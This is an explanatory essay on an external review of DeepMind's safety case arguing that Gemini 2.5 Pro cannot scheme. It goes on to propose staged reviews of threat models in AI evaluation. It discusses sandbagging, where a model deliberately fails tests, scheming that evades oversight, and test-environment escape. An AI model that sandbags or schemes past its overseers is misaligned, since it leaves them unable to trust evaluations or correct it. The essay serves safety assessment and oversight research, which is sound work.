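Inability arguments are weakest where a model might fail tests on purpose. Google DeepMind nevertheless made such an argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in May 2025, Phuong and colleagues argued that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. In April 2026, seven authors from outside the company published a detailed critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists in its 2026 programme.

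### Two premises and a conclusion

The argument starts from the premise that a misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. A model has situational awareness if it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both the premise and the claim are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the premise with published literature and its own threat modelling, and the claim with 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

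The claim about Gemini has some protection against error because lacking either ability is enough to support it. If each set of tests had a 10 percent chance of missing an ability that the model possessed, and the two sets failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. But the failures might not be independent, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could cause both sets to miss its abilities.

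The reviewers thought DeepMind had presented its argument clearly. They also found DeepMind more open about the argument's dependence on tests, and about some of its defeaters, than developers usually are when they publicly justify releasing an AI model.

### How the reviewers worked

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or about four person-months. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, one of the co-authors, helped develop. Their only contact with DeepMind was before the project began, when it clarified the intended top-level claim, and near the end, when it had a chance to comment on a draft.

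The work went roughly in this order:

1. The team read about safety cases and the method.
2. Each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They checked its scope, its purpose, the decision it supported and its logic.
4. They built their own model of the system that the case was supposed to cover.
5. They listed ways that system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
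6. Some members weighed the test evidence while others looked for counter-examples to the premise about harm.
7. They wrote three counter-cases.

The team's pooled doubts from step 2 already included many of the problems that the team documented in later steps. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of these problems. The team never fully developed a few of the early doubts. One was that a model might be partly able to scheme, whereas the case assumed that it either could or could not.

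The list contains 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already acknowledged 10. Of the 10 new ones, 7 concern the conceptual model (the top-level claim or the premise about harm), and only 3 concern the evidence from the tests. The outside reviewers knew which defeaters DeepMind had listed, so nobody can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

### What the case left undefined

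DeepMind did not specify what system the case covered. The reviewers' model of a realistic deployment had 11 components, including the people who assign and review the work, the system's memory, its tools and its safety monitors. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model. This could matter for situational awareness, because most of the tests lasted only one session, and a deployed system with a memory could build up knowledge of its surroundings over many.

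The safety case also did not define severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a threshold, so they set it at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and on a scale that a British security agency uses.

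The deployment setting was also unclear. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams at DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. DeepMind did not describe which tasks the model would do or how people would oversee it. The case was meant to cover only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months, and the review came out eleven months after it. The reviewers point out that, in the meantime, a developer has commercial reasons to improve the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking, because planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

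Even the top-level claim was worded inconsistently. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and its abstract uses the phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers believe that DeepMind chose the diagram's broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm from any cause.

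The choice of wording determines which objections count. The reviewers worked out routes to severe harm that require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, an employee gives an AI agent far too much access in a test environment, and the agent does damage outside it. The unintended internet connection in Anthropic's cyber evaluations caused no severe harm, but it makes this route harder to dismiss. DeepMind could answer that such an accident is not scheming and so lies outside the case, which is fair for the text but not for the claim in the diagram.

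The reviewers also recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, since a model with only one might still cause severe harm. For example, users might give the model information that it would otherwise need situational awareness to work out. Showing that both abilities are absent would address this objection, but would not cover accidents that can happen without either.

### How strong the test evidence was

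The reviewers weighed the test results as Assurance 2.0 recommends, but they rated the evidence in words and did not publish likelihood ratios, because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives these ratings:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
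| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

Claims about what the model did on DeepMind's tests have moderate support, but claims about what it could do when deployed have weak support. The safety case needs at least one of its two claims that the model lacks certain abilities to be true, and both have only weak support.

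One reason is that the totals count similar tests separately. Nine of the 11 awareness tests were variations on a single exercise, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with situational awareness would fail any one test 20 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, such as clumsiness with software tools. It would fail all of 11 independent tests about 2 times in 100 million, but all of 3 about 8 times in 1,000.

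The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. DeepMind had warned that its human comparison scores were noisy, and on two of the five tests the humans did not outscore the model.

The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine each test from several angles and ask what else could explain a failed test. They did not find its outputs directly useful, which fits the wider doubts about confidence figures.

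### What more testing could repair

More runs of DeepMind's stealth tests could improve the estimate of how often Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them, but no result could establish what counts as severe harm or whether it requires stealth.

Suppose assessors are 70 percent confident in the premise about harm and 90 percent confident that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. Their doubts add up to 40 percent, so they can be at least 60 percent confident that the argument is sound. If unlimited testing removed all doubt about the model's abilities, that figure would rise only to 70 percent. Better threat modelling that halved the doubt about the premise would raise it from 60 to 75 percent.

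Some of the weakness in the test evidence can be fixed. Different tests, run on the whole deployed system over many sessions, could strengthen the broad claims that the AI lacks certain abilities. Repeating the existing tests would mostly strengthen the narrow claims, which already have moderate support.

### Two accidents and a rogue trader

The reviewers challenged the premise about harm by looking for cases in which people had caused great damage without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that the damage in both cases came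 from access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage probably met it. The reviewers put the damage in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, though their source is a projection of up to £2.3 billion by the firm Kovrr.

Both cases were accidents, and how much that matters again depends on how DeepMind words its claim. In its diagram, DeepMind claims that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". If CrowdStrike's controls count as default oversight, its outage refutes that claim as written. But in the text, DeepMind claims only that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company.

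Accidents that got past a company's checks are weak evidence about whether deliberate sabotage would succeed. Suppose the checks catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous changes. If staff make 1,000 such changes by mistake over the years, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. A saboteur who makes one attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and, if caught, is unlikely to get another try. But a saboteur might choose a change that is harder to spot than the average mistake, which would raise the chance of success.

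The reviewers mention a better example only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one of its traders had concealed. The trader acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was well above $1 billion. It is debatable whether the trader's stealth was at the top human level, but the case is much closer to scheming than a faulty update is.

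The reviewers' criticism of the premise stands without these examples. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the support for its claim about human oversight, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. For the claim about situational awareness, DeepMind cited two sources as expert consensus. One supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much, and the other also discusses alignment failures that don't require it.

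### Three counter-cases and DeepMind's position

Each counter-case gives a different reason why DeepMind's case does not justify its conclusion. None is meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm.

- **The evaluations cannot bear the weight.** The tests are narrow, DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, and a test of behaviour cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that chose not to use it.
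- **The reliance on human oversight is unjustified.** DeepMind did not describe its oversight in practical terms. AI systems may work faster than people can review, and many copies of one model may share the same fault.
- **Testing the product is not enough.** A deployment decision also needs assurance about the organisation, including how it controls changes to the model, protects its test software and resists commercial pressure to weaken safeguards.

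The objection about oversight damages the argument most. The premise about harm depends on effective oversight, because a model needs exceptional stealth only if its overseers would catch anything less. The objections to the evaluations are also strong, but the reviewers hold the evaluations to a very high standard. They say systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 3 billion representative trials without a failure. DeepMind did not claim to meet this standard, and hardly any AI developer could. The counter-case about the organisation would apply to almost any published set of test results. It is a good reason not to deploy a model on the basis of this safety case alone, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

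DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, but in its original paper it had already acknowledged half of the defeaters the reviewers listed. It called them important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable, so the reviewers treated the defeaters as unresolved.

DeepMind's best defence may be that the reviewers judged a research paper as if it were a licence application. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment. The document released with Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the paper was only a sketch of a method, leaving out a full hazard analysis was reasonable, but relying on the paper to approve a deployment would be a gross error.

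### A robot company and an underived target

In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield, who had worked on the review, published a follow-up with four other authors, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The team spent 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write their software. They considered whether RobotCorp could use DeepMind's safety case as one component of its own, much as a carmaker relies on a supplier's safety documents for a part.

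Doing so would have had little effect. DeepMind's case assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. The reviewers assumed that the case's threshold for severe harm was $1 billion, which would be 100 times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. The case also still had unresolved defeaters. RobotCorp's team withdrew the inherited assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people, because no measurement could test it. They replaced it with a claim about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the company's checks must catch.

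The new top-level claim is much more precise than DeepMind's. The probability that the agent causes unacceptable harm over the next three months must be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products it helps to build. The team divided this risk among its causes:

| Cause | Highest permitted probability |
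|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The figures add up to the target, but the safety case contains no derivation of that target and no assessment of confidence in it. The team lists this as an open defeater of moderate severity. If 1,000 companies each ran this risk every three months, one of them would cause unacceptable harm about every two and a half years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many companies use such agents and how much risk the public already accepts from robots, and the safety case covers neither.

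An arbitrary target also makes the requirements derived from it arbitrary. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent writes a dangerous change into the robots' software, and that physical limits on the robots prevent harm 90 percent of the time. If the checks work independently of those limits, they must catch at least 97.5 percent of such changes to keep the risk from scheming below 1 in 40,000. If the total target were 1 in 1,000, they would need to catch only 75 percent, and if it were 1 in 100,000, they would need to catch 99.75 percent.

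The draft also does not finish dividing up the scheming risk. The agent could cause harm through the robots' software or by acting directly on the company's own systems. The draft allows the software route the full scheming limit of 1 in 40,000 and sets no number for the other, so the total could exceed that limit even if each route met its own requirement.

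## Where to review models and threat assumptions in AI evaluation

Eleven months after DeepMind published its safety case, outside reviewers raised new objections, mostly to its definitions and its premise about harm. DeepMind could have defined severe harm before it ran any tests. Several other fields have rules about when such assumptions must be examined and who may examine them.

### Precedents in other fields

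People who build computer simulations review the conceptual model behind a program separately from the program itself. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) defines conceptual model validation as determining that a model's theories and assumptions are correct and that its representation of the real system is reasonable for its purpose. For example, a team simulating a fire service might assume that emergency calls arrive independently. The program will then underestimate demand on the day of a wildfire, however well the team writes it.

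Sargent recommends that the team validate the conceptual model before programming it, and revise it until it is satisfactory. The team then checks the program, and finally checks whether the outputs are accurate enough. If it changes the model late, it has to repeat the earlier checks. Before development starts, or very soon afterwards, the team should decide how accurate the model needs to be. Validity depends on the question, so a model valid for one use may be invalid for another.

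Model developers often judge validity themselves, but Sargent thinks it is usually better to leave the decision to the model's users or, for large projects, to an independent team. He prefers that independent reviewers work alongside the developers and approve each stage before the next begins. He cites experience with energy models, where a complete independent review of a finished model was extremely costly and slow for what it achieved. If the model is finished, he recommends evaluating only the checks the developers have done. This saves money, but reviewers who follow the developers' list of checks are less likely to notice something missing from it.

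A nuclear plant owner can show that a probabilistic risk assessment is acceptable by having it peer-reviewed against an industry standard. The NRC wants reviewers who understand risk assessment, know the plant's design and operation, and have no conflict of interest. The reviewers check the methods, identify the assumptions that could significantly change the results, and judge whether they are reasonable. Analysts also walk through the plant to confirm that it matches the drawings and records. At the plant with two backup pumps, walking through the basement would have been the most likely way to find the water mark on the wall.

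Analysts may leave a hazard out of the detailed model only if they justify the omission. One acceptable justification is a demonstrably conservative calculation that the hazard would damage the reactor core less than once in a million years. When a technical requirement applies to many parts of the plant, reviewers may count it as met despite isolated mistakes, but the analysts must still correct each mistake or show that it does not matter for the decision. Otherwise, an assessment could pass with one omission that invalidates its result.

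The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, specifies whether an assessor must be at least an independent person, department or organisation. For design and software, the required level of independence depends on how reliable the safety function has to be. Nobody knows that yet during hazard analysis, so for the early stages the level depends on how bad an accident could be. If an accident could kill very many people, an independent organisation must assess even the hazard analysis. Where the standard leaves a choice, new technology, a complex design and a lack of experience with similar systems are reasons to require more independence, and all three apply to advanced AI.

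US bank regulators used to have a well-known rule of this kind. In the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, they asked banks to evaluate the "conceptual soundness" of their financial models, including the judgments behind the design, and to review every model at least once a year. They recognised that a bank can lose money because its model is wrong or because it uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

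The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. On the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, another bank regulator, rescinded the matching 2011 bulletin. The new guidance keeps the review of conceptual soundness and says that banks generally validate a model before its first use. It also keeps "effective challenge", criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. But banks now decide how often to validate, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

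The regulators also excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. They plan to ask for information about how banks use it. Until they go further, the guidance is only an analogous precedent for reviewing AI models. For some models, the guidance treats comparison with other models as a practical alternative to examining the theory. That comparison cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share.

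### Before anyone designs a test

Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a coding model that can run commands on a computer. The developer worries that criminals with little training could use it to break into companies and hold their data for ransom. The top-level claim in its safety case is that the model will add less than $5 million a year to the damage from such attacks. All figures in this example are invented.

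The first review should take place while the evaluation is still being planned. The reviewers could include a safety engineer from outside the evaluation team and an investigator who has worked on real ransom attacks. They need a description of the whole system, including its tools and filters, the plans for who will have access and at what price, the threat model, and the threats the team considered and rejected. In this case, the evaluation team has assumed that people will ask the model for advice in a chat window, but the product team intends to let the model carry out commands itself. The planned tests would therefore examine the wrong system.

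The threat model also needs a route from the AI system to the harm. Researchers who build quantitative models of AI risk want developers to write out each causal pathway and use the results in the safety case. For the ransom attacks, the pathway might have four quantities:

| Quantity | Without the model | If only the success rate changes | If the model also attracts attackers and saves them time |
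|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total damage each year | $10 million | $12 million | $72 million |

A hacking test can measure how the model affects the third quantity. If nothing else changes, the model adds $2 million a year, which is within the limit. If the model also doubles the number of attackers and triples their attempts, it adds $62 million a year. A better hacking test would not reveal the larger increase, but a reviewer can see from the table that nobody has measured the first two rows.

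The total is less reliable than the structure. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81. But the developer can act on the pathway without knowing the exact total. Here it decides to sell access only to verified businesses and to cap how much each account can do. It then records its assumptions that the number of attackers and the number of attempts will not change.

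Bloomfield and Rushby, who approach the problem from safety engineering, note that AI companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit concentrate on hostile users and catastrophic consequences, with no explanation of how those cases were chosen. They want an open assessment of hazards across many possible uses. Developers would then take representative applications through the full engineering process, including hazard analysis, because only a detailed case can show whether the proposed tests and safeguards are adequate. They warn that minor risks can become intolerable when an AI system repeats them on a vast scale. A developer that looked only for an attack on a national power grid could miss thousands of small ransom attacks.

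They also want explicit design-basis threats. For the coding model, one might be three people without professional training who have a month, $5,000 and one stolen business account. Readers can see that this excludes an experienced gang, and can ask why.

Unlike preparing for the largest tsunami, preparing for the most skilled attackers does not cover the lesser cases. An experienced gang may gain nothing from the coding model even if a beginner gains a lot, so a test with only the most skilled attackers could find almost no effect. The developer therefore needs design-basis threats at several levels of attacker skill.

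This review would still be necessary even with a mathematical proof. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to verify an AI system against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. They find that it includes only three of their eight engineering steps. It lacks hazard analysis, validation of the safety requirements and the assurance case, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

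Mistakes at this stage are quick to correct if the evaluation team finds them at once. The team can change "chat window" to "runs commands" in an afternoon. If it finds the mistake after four weeks of designing tests and two weeks of running them, it may have to repeat all six weeks.

### While the team builds the tests

The second review checks whether the tests measure what the threat model requires. A professional penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, could do much of this review, as long as they did not write the exercises. They need the exercises, the scoring program, sample solutions and records from a trial run. An engineer should separately examine the test environment and be allowed to try to escape it.

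Suppose the evaluation asks beginners to break into a simulated company, with and without the model. In the trial run, 25 percent of attempts succeed without it and 30 percent with it. The team concludes that the model raises the success rate by a fifth. If the same ratio holds for real attacks, which is a further assumption, their success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 percent.

The penetration tester reads the records and finds that the scoring program counts a break-in only if it follows the route its designers expected. With the model's help, beginners had broken in on 50 percent of attempts, often by other routes. The model therefore doubles their success rate. The expected damage is $20 million a year, of which the model adds $10 million, twice the limit. The developer installs filters that block requests for help with attacks. It then repeats the trial with correct scoring, and the success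 rate with the model falls to 30 percent.

The reviewers should audit every exercise if there are few enough. If 4 of 40 exercises were faulty, a random sample of 10 would miss all 4 about 30 percent of the time. Checking all 40 at two hours each would take one person 80 hours, or about two weeks. Someone should also search the model's training data for the exercises and their solutions, although a memorised solution could help beginners only if real targets resembled the test.

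The engineer's job is closer to a nuclear plant walkdown. Anthropic's experience shows that a diagram with no internet connection is not enough. The engineer should try to get online from the test machines, including through any service the machines use to install software. Once the model has broken into a real company, the developer cannot undo the intrusion by repeating the test.

The team should also set the scoring rules and the pass mark before seeing the results, following Sargent's advice on accuracy. This matters most where different ways of scoring cheating would give very different results. A developer that chooses the rule afterwards will be tempted to pick one that lets it release the model.

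A reviewer who sees only the exercises and the scores cannot catch an error in the threat model. The penetration tester might correctly certify that the test measures how well beginners break into companies, without knowing that the developer also plans to sell the model to more experienced people.

### Before the decision to release

The third review covers the whole safety case. Different people have written the threat model, run the tests, built the filters and planned the product, so the reviewers look for places where the parts do not fit together, though each may be sound by itself. They need the complete argument, the run records, the list of unresolved defeaters and the exact configuration that customers will receive.

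For the coding model, the tests support the claim that beginners using the filtered version succeed 0.6 percent of the time. But under the product plan, security companies get a version without filters, because the filters would block their legitimate work. Beginners using that version would succeed 1 percent of the time. The evaluation team had not heard of the unfiltered version, and the product team had assumed that the tests covered it.

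Criminals might steal or fraudulently obtain accounts for the unfiltered version. The model would add $2.8 million a year if a tenth of the attackers did so, and $6 million if half did. The total stays below the limit only if fewer than 37.5 percent of attackers get unfiltered access, and nobody has estimated that share. The reviewers can ask for evidence about account theft, or for stricter checks on the unfiltered version.

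Someone should also compare the safety case with the developer's other safety cases. The Federal Reserve tells banks to consider the combined risk from models that depend on the same data or assumptions. If the developer also relies on the same account checks to prevent help with biological weapons, one weakness in those checks could defeat both safety cases.

IEC 61508 would suggest review by an independent organisation if the possible harm includes many deaths. For a pilot with fifty employees, a separate department may be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly want assessors to consider how critical the decision is, as well as how critical the system is. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a more critical decision than selling access, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

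Errors found this late waste testing, and they are also harder to get fixed. The developer may have announced a release date and promised the model to customers, and its managers will look for reasons to treat a new objection as minor. The reviewers therefore need influence, which bank regulators include in "effective challenge". Someone who can only write comments may find the error but fail to prevent the release.

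A complete examination at this stage can also take longer than the schedule allows, as the four person-months for the DeepMind review suggest. If the earlier reviews left good records, the final reviewers can check a sample of them and spend most of their time on the connections between the parts.

### After release

The safety case should have an expiry date, by which the developer must renew it or restrict the model. The 2011 bank guidance set a maximum of one year between reviews, which may be too long for an AI system whose tools and users change every few months. For the coding model, the developer might choose six months.

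Some events should reopen the case sooner:

- The developer gives the model a new tool or changes who can use it.
- Somebody publishes a way around the filters.
- Investigators trace a real attack to the model.
- Another evaluator finds a fault in the same set of exercises.

One person should be responsible for watching for these events and have access to usage data and incident reports, as well as the authority to restrict the model immediately. The evaluation team can decide which tests to repeat, but outsiders should review any change to the threat model. Similarly, the NRC lets analysts maintain a nuclear risk assessment model themselves but requires peer review for an upgrade.

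The NRC also wants analysts to consider the cumulative effect of changes. Suppose the developer speeds up the coding model in five separate updates, each of which lets attackers make 20 percent more attempts. The first raises the added damage from $2 million to $4.4 million a year, still under the limit. After all five, attackers make about 2.5 times as many attempts, and the added damage is nearly $20 million a year. A reviewer who looked at each update separately could approve all of them.

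Monitoring after release can also expose errors that earlier reviewers missed. The safety case predicts 60 successful attacks a year instead of 50. Chance could easily move the yearly count by 10, so investigators could not confirm that prediction in one year. But if the model had doubled the number of attackers and tripled their attempts, there would be about 30 successful attacks a month instead of 4. Investigators would probably notice that something was wrong even from incomplete reports. Monitoring is therefore best at detecting the largest errors, but it detects them only after attackers have harmed companies.

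### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

Many companies build products on AI models that they did not develop. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the early engineering steps properly, because it does not know the environment in which people will use the model. The companies that build the applications must therefore do that work. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with aviation, where the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but examines software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

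In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish making AI safe from using AI safely. They consider the first intractable for models whose workings nobody understands in detail. They want regulation to focus on the deployed system. A company that knows what its system is for can identify the possible harms, work out how dependable the system must be, and then add outside checks on the AI component.

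Under this division, a hospital that uses a language model to sort patients' messages would decide what happens if the model misses an emergency. The developer would tell the hospital how it tested the model and where the model is known to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to share their assurance material with such customers and give them a way to connect their own checks.

Customers do not always get this material. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or method, but it still expects banks to validate the model and understand its conceptual soundness. A bank can test a credit model against its own lending records. The hospital can test the language model on old messages, but it cannot easily tell whether a problem in training makes the model unreliable in a rare emergency.

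The division works less well for misuse. A criminal who buys access to the coding model is in a sense its deployer, and will not carry out a hazard analysis for the victims. Each legitimate customer sees only its own accounts, while the developer can see patterns across all of them. The developer therefore has to keep responsibility for the cyber-misuse case. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that harm from general-purpose systems may come from what they can do as well as from their failures.

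Developers also need a hazard analysis for their own use of a model in testing, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2025 that existential threats from AI were remote and a distraction from more immediate harms. Many AI safety researchers disagree. There is reason to examine the deployed system on either view, since someone who expects an AI system to seize power also needs to know what it can reach and who would stop it.

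### What outside reviewers can reach at present

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its models are. These reports describe possible routes to harm as well as test results, so an outside reviewer can question the threat model. But the reviewer still starts from the developer's list of routes, usually after the tests are over. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, focused mainly on what the model could do on a set of tasks.

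In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. A developer would have to write much of each case before it had a finished model to test, so the argument would depend heavily on assumptions about what the model might do during training, what it could access and how anyone would notice. Reviewers could then examine threat assumptions earlier than in the usual assessment before release. This would protect against the developer's own blind spots only if outsiders could examine the case and delay the run.

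Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's organisation, could in principle reach all four review points. They can hear about a change in the product before it appears in a report. However, an evaluator who is allowed to test a finished model but not to attend planning meetings will see little more than an outside tester. Evaluators who work with the same team for years may also come to share its assumptions.

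The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to develop scenarios for large-scale risks and to model those risks. They must report their analysis to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and update it if later events undermine their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The AI Office can therefore see the threat model, but independent outside evaluators may never see the scenarios, because the code's provisions for them mainly concern tests of the AI model.

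Illinois has a law on auditing AI developers. What an audit can reveal depends on what the auditors check. If they check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, they can find a skipped test or an unreported result. But the developer of the coding model could pass that audit by following a plan that considered only chat advice. The auditors would examine the threat model only if they could also assess whether the plan was adequate.

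### Delay, secrecy and shared assumptions

Four reviews could lengthen the schedule, and developers may object to the delay. Suppose the first review takes two weeks and prevents a six-week repeat of the tests whenever it finds a serious mistake. It saves time on average only if it finds such a mistake more than one time in three. A careful team may make serious mistakes less often than that, so some early reviews will lengthen the schedule, and the developer has to justify them by the harm they might prevent. The developer can reduce the delay by letting reviewers work alongside the team, as Sargent recommends. The Federal Reserve also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete in urgent cases, with limits on its use and closer monitoring. A developer could similarly release the coding model to a few known customers first.

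Secrecy makes threat models harder to review. A detailed threat model for a cyberattack may help attackers, and a developer may also want to protect its commercial plans. The developer could show the full version to a few vetted reviewers and publish only the general type of attacker and the reviewers' conclusions. Fewer people could then notice a missing threat, and the vetted reviewers may have similar backgrounds. But much of what reviewers need is safe to publish. For example, DeepMind could have defined "severe harm" and "internal deployment" without helping anyone misuse its model.

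Reviewers from another organisation can still share the developer's assumptions, because they may have studied in the same places, used the same benchmarks or previously worked for the developer. The NRC requires its reviewers to know the plant and have no conflict of interest, but people who meet both requirements are hard to find when few understand a technology. One remedy is to ask reviewers to write their own list of threats before they see the developer's. Another is to include people who know the potential victims' systems. For the ransom attacks, the manager of a small hospital's computer network may know about weaknesses that no AI evaluator has considered.

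The last danger is that people stop thinking once somebody has signed, as happened with the Nimrod. Adding reviews can make this worse if each reviewer assumes that another has checked the threat model, so a company can't tell how rigorous its reviewers are by counting signatures. The Federal Reserve now tells banks that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation.

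Developers could test whether reviewers catch gross errors by occasionally planting one. For the coding model, they could remove the unfiltered version from the system description and see whether reviewers notice from the product plan that it is missing. If the reviewers approve the case without noticing, the developer should not rely on their approval of the real one. The developer would have to restore the missing version and tell everyone about the exercise before making any decision, or the test could itself introduce a gross error.
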